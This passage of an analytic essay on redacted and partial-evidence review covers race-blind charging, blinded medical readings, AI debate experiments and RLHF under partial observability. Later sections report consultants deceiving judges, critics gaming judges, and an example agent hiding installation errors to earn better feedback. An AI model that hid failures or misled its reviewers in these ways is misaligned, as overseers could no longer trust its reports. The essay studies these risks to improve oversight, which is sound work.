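California has since made a similar two-stage review compulsory. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, report that prosecutors used the team's newer software on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The law requires masking race, names and skin colour, and Commission on State Mandates documents limit this duty to the police report's narrative. The software also masks locations and more physical details.

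Both studies tested whether someone could still guess what the masking hid. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a guesser, given one file from each group, can tell which is which. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1.

| Information available | Was a Black suspect involved? (2021) | Was the arrested person non-White? (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked report | 0.92 | 0.82 |
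| Report masked as California requires | – | 0.70 |
| Report with locations and more details masked | 0.75 by software, 0.65–0.70 by a person | 0.63 |
| Basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Only one person guessed race in the 2021 study, a member of the research team, who did little better than software given only the alleged offence. Software given the masked report did clearly better than the offence-only software, so some clues to race remained. An experienced prosecutor who knows the county might notice clues that the researcher missed. All the 2026 figures come from software, and they depend on the masking having removed everything it was supposed to.

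Walia and colleagues found that 3.3% of masked reports still contained a name, a mention of race or a physical description that the law requires prosecutors to hide. General-purpose privacy tools did far worse on the same reports. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 67% of them, and Microsoft's Presidio did so in 71%. The reports are long and a single miss counts as a failure, but one miss can be enough to identify someone.

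### Whether masking changed the decisions

In the 2021 pilot, prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases they had first reviewed with race masked and 52% of the others. After adjusting for the alleged crime, the prosecutor and other differences, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant effect of masking on charging. The estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 40% lower odds of a charge to 40% higher. There may also have been little racial bias for masking to correct, because six years of earlier decisions at the same office showed little sign of it.

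The largest gap in the raw figures was for Hispanic suspects. Prosecutors charged 68% of these suspects when they had reviewed the case with race masked and 51% when they hadn't. The paper describes the differences between groups as generally small, but this 17-point gap is not small. It could reflect which cases prosecutors chose to review on the platform. The researchers also had to infer from surnames which suspects were Hispanic.

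Evidence of racial bias among prosecutors elsewhere is mixed. In *Race and Class*, Robertson, Baughman and Wright gave prosecutors invented cases that differed only in the defendant's race or class, which is the most direct way to test whether a detail biases them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that this experiment found no evidence of racial bias in charging, but they also cite a study of 36,659 people in the federal system that traced much of the racial gap in sentencing to the prosecutor's initial choice of charges.

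The pilot's preliminary decisions bear more directly on redacted review. The paper sets them beside the final decisions for 416 cases:

| | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision: charge | 187 | 95 |
| First decision: dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors reversed themselves in 144 cases, or 35%. With the final decision as the reference label, prosecutors correctly recommended charges at first review in 79% of the cases they later charged and wrongly recommended them in 53% of the cases they later dismissed. Kappa between the two decisions is only 0.27.

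Masking race can't explain all of this, because the final review not only restored the hidden details but also added photographs, video and later reports. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may be harsher toward people without names, may expect the full file to contain more evidence than it does, or may lean toward charging to avoid explaining a later switch from dismissal. A fairer test of masking would give a second group of prosecutors only the same police report, with race and names showing.

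The reversals suggest that stopping at the first stage would be risky in AI review. A team that hides a transcript's background to make its reviewers fairer may also hide facts that would change many verdicts. The prosecutors took a second look at every case, whereas escalation provides one only for doubtful cases.

### The larger trial

A much larger experiment should give a better estimate of the effect on racial bias. In its registration, *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned to randomly assign 49,000 cases at five sites to race-blind or ordinary review. They calculated an 81% chance of detecting the effect if prosecutors charged Black and Hispanic suspects 2.75 percentage points more often than others and masking removed 90% of that gap. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that their team had recently finished a randomised trial of race-blind charging,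 but gave no results.

The planned outcomes are the gap in charging rates, the overall charging rate and review time. None of these measures whether the decisions were right, and prosecutors could treat all groups equally while deciding worse overall. Walia and colleagues describe one way this might happen. If most suspects in a county come from a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may picture every masked suspect as a member of that group and penalise them all. People looking at blurred photographs also reported imagining what they couldn't see, so hiding a detail may not stop a reviewer from thinking about it.

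The clearest counterpart in AI evaluation is the model's name. A reviewer who works for its maker, or who has just read about a rival's safety failure, might judge the same reply differently depending on which company's model wrote it. Few rules about harmful replies depend on who made the model, so hiding the name should remove almost nothing reviewers need. Some models have a recognisable style, so researchers should ask reviewers to guess the model before assuming that the masking worked.

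### Patients' histories

Almost everyone agrees that a prosecutor shouldn't consider race. It is harder to decide whether a radiologist should see a patient's medical history. Someone who has been coughing up blood is more likely to have a tumour, so the history helps with diagnosis, but knowing it may also make the radiologist see a tumour in a harmless shadow.

Radiologists commonly read scans with some knowledge of the patient's history. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed the research because it was unclear whether this made readings more or less accurate. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, some studies suggest that radiologists benefit from the history, while others found that it biased them and led to more false positives. One suspected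 cause of this bias is anchoring, in which people stick too closely to a first impression.

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* explains that comparing the accuracy of readings with and without the history can make the history seem to improve readings when it has made them worse. As an invented example, suppose that half of a group of patients are ill, that the history alone gives the right answer 80% of the time, and that a radiologist who hasn't seen it is right 75% of the time. If the radiologist then reads the history and simply repeats what it suggests, the radiologist's accuracy rises to 80%, so the history seems to have helped.

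But the doctor who ordered the scan already knew the history, and so has learned nothing from the scan. If the scan had been read blind, the doctor could have compared the reading with the history. If errors in the two are independent, they will agree on 65% of patients, and the shared diagnosis will be right for about 92% of those. The doctor can then order further tests for the other 35%. The paper therefore proposes comparing the history plus a blind reading with the history plus an informed one.

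An AI company could make the same mistake by telling reviewers that an automated classifier has flagged a reply. The reviewers' measured accuracy might rise because they were copying the classifier. If the company then treated a reviewer's verdict and the classifier's flag as two separate reasons to act, it would be counting the classifier twice.

This argument doesn't justify hiding everything, because a patient's history can help a radiologist see where to look. If the radiologist misses a fracture in a blind reading, nobody can find it from that reading alone. Reading the scan twice, first blind and then with the history, takes longer but keeps the benefits of both methods, as long as the radiologist records the first reading before seeing the history.

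Accuracy in a blinded study may also differ from accuracy in a clinic. In a systematic review of bias in imaging studies, Boone notes that researchers generally keep the people reading the images from seeing earlier investigations, whereas doctors in daily practice know the patient's history. Similarly, a test in which reviewers see only an AI's replies may not predict how well the same reviewers will do when they can see the whole case.

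### Committees that don't know the treatment

In some clinical trials, a committee of doctors decides whether a patient had a heart attack or another event the trial is counting, without knowing which treatment the patient received. Knowing the treatment would add almost nothing useful to this decision and could bias it. An electrocardiogram and a blood test mean the same thing whichever drug the patient took, but a doctor who believes in the new drug may be more reluctant to record a heart attack in someone taking it.

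Comparing the committee's verdicts with the hospital doctors' can't isolate the effect of hiding the treatment. The hospital doctors may know the treatment, but they have also examined the patient, while the committee has only a file. If the two groups disagree, the committee may have been less biased or may have lacked something the hospital doctors saw. If they agree, the hospital doctors may have been unbiased, or biased selection of what went into the file may have affected both groups. Having a second committee read the same files with the treatment visible would separate the effect of blinding from the effect of judging from a file.

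A committee also can't correct errors in cases that nobody sends to it. If hospital doctors dismiss a patient's chest pain as indigestion because they trust the drug, the committee may never hear of it. An outside panel that checks an AI company's incident reports has the same weakness if the company decides which incidents to report.

### A detail that both informs and biases

For some rules, the detail a reviewer needs to judge correctly can also bias them. Many groups have words that outsiders use as insults and members use affectionately among themselves. A reviewer deciding whether such a word is hateful needs to know whether the speaker belongs to the group. But knowing this may lead a prejudiced reviewer to see aggression in anything members of the group write.

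Suppose a platform has 100 messages containing such a word. Group members wrote 60 of them, 6 of which are hostile, and outsiders wrote 40, 32 of which are hostile. If the messages otherwise look alike, a reviewer who doesn't know the speakers' groups is most accurate when passing them all, which gives 62% accuracy but catches no hostile messages. Flagging every message by an outsider raises accuracy to 86% and recall to 84%, but it also deletes eight friendly messages and passes six hostile ones because of who wrote them.

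A statistical link alone therefore doesn't make a detail diagnostic here. Where a suspect lives may predict whether a court will convict, but a prosecutor shouldn't charge someone for living there. The speaker's group is relevant to the slur because the rule concerns the word's meaning, which depends partly on who is speaking. The speaker's group would be irrelevant to judging a plain threat in the same message.

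California deals with part of this problem by exempting hate crimes, homicide, domestic violence and sex crimes from race-blind review, according to GovTech. The exemption makes sense for hate crimes, where the victim's group may be part of what the prosecutor has to prove. But it removes protection against bias in cases where race is likely to be prominent.

A reviewer could instead give two verdicts before learning anything about the speaker, one assuming the speaker belongs to the group and one assuming they don't. If the verdicts match, nobody needs to reveal the speaker's group. If they differ, the platform can disclose that single fact and apply the verdict already on record. The reviewer never sees a name or photograph and can't adjust the standard after learning who wrote the message.

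This would work only when the platform knows the speaker's group, which it often won't. It also can't hide clues in the wording. Walia and colleagues argue that masking software should not alter a victim's words in African American Vernacular English, because prosecutors need the facts as the victim gave them, even though the dialect may reveal the victim's race. Paraphrasing a possible slur into standard English would hide the dialect, but it could remove the evidence that the speaker was joking with a friend.

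## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the source document

A company that picks excerpts for an outside auditor has a stake in the verdict, unlike the software that masked California's police reports for prosecutors making charging decisions. An AI system that shows a reviewer parts of its own work may in effect have one too, if its training rewarded answers that people approved of. Researchers have studied this problem by hiding a document from a judge and letting people or models whose goal is a particular verdict choose the excerpts.

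The document is usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. The judge gets a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them right. Advocates who have read the story argue for whichever answer the researchers assign them, and can support it with short quotations. Software checks each quotation against the text, so the judge knows the words are genuine. In debate, two advocates defend opposing answers. In consultancy, a single advocate defends one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge isn't told when.

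*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. The experiments in this section are the closest match yet to overseeing an AI from excerpts.

### Letting opponents choose the evidence

The idea for these experiments comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers they couldn't check alone. Its central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the material is too large for a person to read, each debater reveals small parts of it. A debater who reveals a misleading part risks losing when the opponent reveals the part that corrects it. According to the paper, this works only if debaters can't fake what they reveal, which is why later experiments check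 quotations.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small test in which a classifier identified handwritten digits from only a few pixels of each image. When two competing programs chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. It was therefore more accurate with four pixels chosen by the programs than with six chosen without them.

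Evidence chosen to support one side can mislead people. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) gave people exam questions about a passage, with four possible answers and at most one sentence of the passage. Without any sentence, people picked a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. They picked it 31.1% of the time when a program had chosen a sentence to support it, and 30.4% of the time when a person had chosen the sentence. Every sentence was genuine, so checking that the quotations were real would not have helped.

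When programs supporting different answers each contributed sentences, people could answer accurately from about 20% of the passage.

### Short debates that did not help

The first debates about long stories did not help judges answer questions about them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story, enough time to search it but not to read it. For each question, the workers saw the story alone, the story with quotations that paid writers had chosen to support each answer, or the story with both the quotations and the writers' arguments. The writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose the answer they supported.

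Workers were least accurate when they had only the story and most accurate when they also had the quotations but not the advocates' arguments about them.

The two writers had worked separately, so neither had pointed out flaws in the other's case. The team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and kept only the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not significant.

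One of the questions shows why a genuine quotation may not establish which answer is right. The question was what an alien ship mainly cared about. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The line that the masters "merely wish to question and examine you" appeared only in a counter-argument.

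Judges in the follow-up could also decline to answer, much as a reviewer might escalate an item. The payment scheme at first encouraged them to answer if they were at least 60% sure, and later only if they were at least 75% sure. Among judges who saw quotations without arguments, the share of questions declined rose from 8% to 23%, but wrong answers fell only from 17.1% to 13.7%, hardly more than if the judges had declined the extra questions at random. If reviewers are no better than these judges at sensing their own mistakes, they will mostly escalate items they would have judged correctly.

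### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge and used better debaters. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. In each round the advocates could quote up to 500 characters between them, or about 1.8% of the story. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue, which slightly reduced their score if they did.

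Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime, so the comparison was not properly randomised.

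Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, although they saw less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). This is partly because unsure judges asked for more rounds, so the figures don't show that longer excerpts make judges less accurate. But the extra quotations in consultancies clearly didn't make up for hearing from only one side.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (about 13 of 25), the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Judges could ask for the evidence, but they often didn't know what to ask for because they couldn't read the story. Overall, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time.

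In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure of their verdict in a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The study was too small to show that the protocols were equally good, since the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. GPT-4 was a poor debater, quoting less than half as much new text per round as people did and often repeating itself. It was even worse at lying as a consultant, since judges were right 87% of the time when it defended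 the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Consultancy may have done well only because GPT-4 lied badly, and better models may lie more convincingly.

### More persuasive AI advocates

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. In the main test, 21 trained human judges answered 47 questions. The judges saw at most 900 words per question, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

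| Judges and advocates | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (other readers) |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

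Human judges scored 88% when judging from a debate, but this is not directly comparable to the 89% scored by people who read the whole story. The 89% comes from the team that built the question set, whose readers answered a larger group of hard questions and had four answers to choose from instead of two. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they expect that people who read the story would have scored above 89% on those questions. The 60% for unaided judges is also an inexact baseline, because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

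The AI judges give a fairer comparison because the same model answered the same questions with and without the story. It scored 92.5% with the story and 76% with a debate instead, so debate made up for only part of the missing story.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were. This is likely because the models' training had already made them good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so choosing the most persuasive draft improved the arguments for wrong answers more. A judge in consultancy can't tell whether a convincing case comes from an honest consultant or a dishonest one. In a debate, the honest side also becomes more persuasive, and it can quote the passages that the other side avoids.

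Leaving out evidence was an even more common cause of error here than in the earlier experiment. Human judges failed to get key evidence from the consultant in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong. Judges who asked for contrary evidence and received none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or whether none existed. An auditor who asks a company for logs that contradict its report and receives none has the same problem.

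Quotations seem to help judges more than commentary does. When Khan and colleagues tested AI judges with different kinds of evidence, accuracy was highest when advocates could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. This fits the crowdworkers' results in the 90-second experiment. Without verified quotations, an advocate could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The choice of quotations also matters. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

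These judges were better at sensing their own mistakes than the ones who could decline to answer. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. If 100 debates produced 12 wrong verdicts, escalating the 35 least certain would therefore catch about eight of the errors. That is a good result, but the judges had been trained, and the researchers had dropped nine of the original 30 judges.

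Combining up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, also raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Extra reviewers can't recover evidence that none of them has seen, but some of these judges may have read a transcript in which the honest debater chose better quotes. Khan and colleagues don't know how much of the gain came from better quotes and how much from averaging out the judges' mistakes.

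### If the consultant usually tells the truth

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because it makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, which real AI systems don't do. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges and separately examined cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway. On tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, the consultant's own answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with this kind of consultancy than with a similar form of debate.

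But a judge who believed everything this consultant said would score 88% and catch none of its errors. The judges came fairly close to believing everything, and the consultant convinced them as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. A company that wants the highest average accuracy might therefore prefer the consultant, while a safety reviewer looking for rare failures would do better with debate.

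In the same experiments, every AI judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article itself. Debate is a substitute for the original when reviewers can't see it or don't have time to read it, but a poor reason to withhold it otherwise.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Later experiments have tested whether debate still helps when no document is hidden but the judge lacks knowledge or skill. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported 507 human judgments on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or an exchange with a single consultant, and then chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

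Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The 507 judgments were spread over five conditions, and the debate percentages match a group of 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68% for their final accuracy. They may therefore have done no better than chance. They also started well below 50%, so some of the gain could be drift back towards it. The debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is far below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-story experiments.

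Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds. Results with AI judges fit this explanation, though they varied a great deal. GPT-5.2, which probably had many of the facts already, went from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also note, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that debate's advantage in earlier work shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. That is a limitation for using debate to supervise AI systems far more capable than people, but it is more encouraging for redacted review, where missing evidence is the main problem.

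In one set of experiments, an AI judge saw a programming or logic problem and a proposed answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more right ones. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections rather than repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit with less computation.

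Critics can mislead judges too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Adding a critic made it harder for the model to learn to fool the judge. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, even when the answer was correct, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which critics learned to win with spurious objections, which would cause false alarms in a safety review.

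### What carries over to reviewing AI outputs

These experiments suggest that an auditor who gets 6% of a company's logs, all chosen by the company, could be worse off than one who gets 3%, half of them chosen by a critic who has read all the logs. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving every judge the same number of quoted characters and varying whether the quotes are chosen by one advocate, by two opponents, by the judge from a table of contents, or at random.

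Debate would keep the source document only partly confidential. Judges in the 2023 debates saw 3.5% of the story word for word, but the debaters also wrote more than twice that amount in their own words, much of it about the plot. The critic also has to see the whole document, so a company could use debate to keep its code from the reviewer only if it trusted the critic with the code.

The judges also had an easier question than most reviewers do. They knew that one of two answers was right, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. A reviewer checking a chatbot's logs doesn't know this, and the real violation may be something that neither advocate has mentioned. Half the answers in the experiments were wrong, and the same error rate produces more false alarms per violation caught when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers make the wrong call on 12% of items, as Khan and colleagues'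 judges did in debates, and that 10 of 1,000 outputs break a rule. If the error rate is the same for both kinds of item, the reviewers will catch about nine of the 10 violations but also flag about 119 harmless outputs.

Using fiction helps because judges can't know the answer beforehand. But the researchers chose questions on which careful readers agreed, which leaves out the borderline cases that reviewers find hardest. Some violations are also difficult to show with quotations. If an AI agent deleted files without asking for permission, an excerpt can show the deletion but not that the rest of the log contains no request. Even in the stories, 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

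The most important difference is that every hidden-story debate included someone who had read the whole text and was defending the right answer, which an AI company can't guarantee. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaw, and two advocates who work for the company may prefer not to mention a flaw they find. The judge would then see the advocates disagree over minor points and might take their disagreement as a sign that nothing had been hidden. A more realistic experiment would sometimes give both advocates a reason to avoid the same passage and measure how often the judge noticed.

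## What mathematics says about judging from partial evidence

Better debaters and more careful judges would have improved many of the results in the hidden-story experiments. But if two originals look exactly the same after redaction, nobody who sees only the redacted versions can tell them apart, however skilled they are.

Suppose 100 logged conversations contain the earlier chatbot reply, "Yes, that amount is fine", with the user's question masked. In 30 of them the user had asked about a heart medicine, which makes the reply a violation, and in the other 70 about plant food. A reviewer gets the highest accuracy, 70%, by passing all 100, but catches no violations. Flagging 30 at random would lower accuracy to about 58% and catch only about nine violations.

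The most accurate reviewer possible knows how often items that look the same after redaction break the rule, and flags them all if more than half do. The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 replies, grouped by how they look after redaction.

| How the redacted reply looks | Replies | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 800 | 10 |
| Doubtful | 150 | 45 |
| Clearly bad | 50 | 45 |

A reviewer who flags only the clearly bad replies makes about 10 + 45 + 5 = 60 errors. That gives 94% accuracy, the highest anyone can reach from these redacted versions, but the reviewer catches only 45% of the bad replies.

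The most accurate rule may not be the best one. If one missed violation is as bad as nine wrong flags, the reviewer should flag any reply with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. That includes the doubtful replies, and flagging them raises recall to 90% but lowers accuracy to 88%. Escalating them instead to someone who judges originals perfectly also gives 90% recall, with 98.5% accuracy, but requires opening 150 originals. Neither policy catches the 10 violations that look harmless.

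### Why less information can help people

An ideal reasoner never makes better decisions, on average, from a redacted version than from the original, because they could redact the original themselves and decide from that. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result, which also shows that when neither of two versions can be made from the other, each is better for some decisions. For example, a greyscale image keeps fine detail and a blurred colour image keeps colour, so neither is better for every rule a moderator might have to apply.

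People aren't ideal reasoners, so they can judge better with less evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a numerical example that fits a reviewer well. Suppose half of a set of items break a rule. The reviewer gains 20 points for a correct flag, loses 30 for a wrong one and scores zero for a pass, so flagging is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 60%. The reviewer then notices a detail that raises the chance from 50% to about 56%. An ideal reasoner would still pass the item. A reviewer who overreacts and thinks the chance is 62.5% will flag it and lose about 1.9 points on average, but would have passed it if the detail had been hidden.

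For reviewers who underreact to evidence in the way Whitmeyer describes, more information can be worse than less, although some is never worse than none. Suppose a reviewer's belief moves only half as far from 50% as it should. A simple version of the evidence sorts items into two groups, one with a 0% chance of a violation and one with a 75% chance. A more detailed version splits the second group in half, into items with a 62.5% chance and items with an 87.5% chance. With the simple version, the reviewer flags the whole second group and earns an average of 5 points per item. With the detailed version, the reviewer believes the 62.5% items have only a 56% chance, passes them, and earns an average of about 4.6 points. An ideal reasoner would earn 5 points with either version.

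Whitmeyer proves that almost any consistent distortion of this kind leads to some decision in which less information would be better. The proof doesn't identify which decision or which information, so it gives no general reason to redact. Whether hiding a detail helps still depends on whether that detail informs or biases the reviewer.

### What escalation saves

Escalation is supposed to limit how many originals people see while keeping most of the accuracy of full review. Suppose a company has 10,000 items, of which 500 break a rule. Reviewers who see redacted versions escalate 90% of the violations and 10% of the other items. A second group reviews the originals of the escalated items, catching 95% of the violations and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones.

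| | Full review of every item | Redacted review, then escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Originals opened | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| Violating originals opened | 500 | 450 |
| Violations caught | 475 | 427.5 |
| Recall | 95% | 85.5% |
| Harmless items flagged | 190 | 19 |

Reviewers open 86% fewer originals, but only 10% fewer violating ones. The first group's job is to pass violations on to the second, so the more violations it catches, the more harmful material the second group sees.

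This is a large gain for privacy, since 8,600 items stay unopened. It does little for reviewers' health, and may make some of them worse off. Violations make up 5% of the originals opened under full review and 32% of those opened after escalation. If ten people shared the full queue, each would open 50 violating originals. If two specialists handled all the escalated items, each would open 225. The reviewers who screen the redacted versions also still see all 500 violations in that form, which may be no less upsetting, judging by Lewitzka and colleagues' results for blur.

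Recall falls because two people in a row have to recognise each violation, and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Doctors use the same formula when they give a second test only to patients whose first test was positive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, which is about tropical diseases, explains that doctors typically start with a highly sensitive test, which catches nearly every case, and confirm with a highly specific one. Redacted review instead starts with the reviewers most likely to miss something, and the second group can't recover what the first group misses.

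Multiplying the two figures assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often make this assumption, although real test results may be correlated. The assumption matters little here. If full review would catch 475 of the 500 violations, the two stages together must catch between 425 and 450 however their mistakes overlap, so recall is between 85% and 90%.

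The first group can spare reviewers much harmful material only by deciding many violations without anyone opening the original. Suppose that 300 of the 450 escalated violations are obvious even when redacted, and the first group flags them itself, along with 30 harmless items that look just as bad. The second group then opens 150 violating originals instead of 450. Recall rises to 88.5%, because the second group can no longer pass any of the 300 by mistake, but wrong flags rise from 19 to about 48. A company only measuring how often its model misbehaves might accept that. On a social media platform, the extra wrong flags would mean more harmless posts deleted, and anyone handling an appeal would probably have to open the original.

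### When reviewers' verdicts train the AI

In the example above, a missed violation doesn't affect later items, but it can if the reviewers' verdicts also train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, software learns to predict which they prefer, and training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. If people see only part of what the AI did, training rewards whatever looks good in that part.

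Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. They use three quantities:

- The reviewer's belief is the probability they give to each possible course of events, based on what they can see.
- The true return is the total value, by the reviewer's own standards, of what actually happened.
- The apparent return is the average return of the courses of events the reviewer thinks possible, weighted by the belief.

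They assume that a reviewer comparing two logs is more likely to prefer the one with the higher apparent return:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (apparent return of A − apparent return of B)))

Here β measures how consistently the reviewer picks the log that looks better. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always produce the same log, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average apparent return. (A policy is the AI's rule for choosing what to do.)

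When the apparent return is higher than the true return, the difference is an overestimation error. When it is lower, the difference is an underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a better one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** reviewers overestimate the policy more, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** reviewers underestimate the policy less, but it is truly worse.

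Overjustification is less intuitive, because giving reviewers a more accurate picture sounds helpful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The adviser ends up better informed about the student's work, but it would have been better to divide the hour between reviewing that work and planning.

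Their main theorem compares the truly best policy, which RLHF would not choose even with unlimited comparisons, with a worse policy that it would choose. If the same events always produce the same log, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy, averaged over everything that might happen:

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

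The policy that RLHF chooses has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. This is possible only if the chosen policy has a larger overestimation error than the best policy (deceptive inflation), a smaller underestimation error (overjustification), or both.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that installs software while a reviewer reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, and the log records that this succeeded. It can then stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. A successful installation always appears in the log. A failed one produces an error message in the log unless the agent has added a short command that hides errors. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

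Stopping is worth 1 point to the reviewer, success 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. The installation works half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure, so the reviewer values the log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2 points.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | Average true return | Average apparent return |
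|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to install CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF will train the agent to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because logs without error messages get better feedback.

A more suspicious reviewer could prevent this. With these values, RLHF stops favouring hidden errors once the reviewer thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure. The threshold depends on how much worse the reviewer considers a hidden failure than a visible one. In the example, the difference is one point. If it were 15 points, the threshold would fall to one in four.

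But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the reviewer is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the reviewer values that at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors showing is worth −2.5, and the reviewer values it correctly. RLHF will therefore train the agent to attempt an installation that usually fails, because the error message proves that the agent isn't hiding anything.

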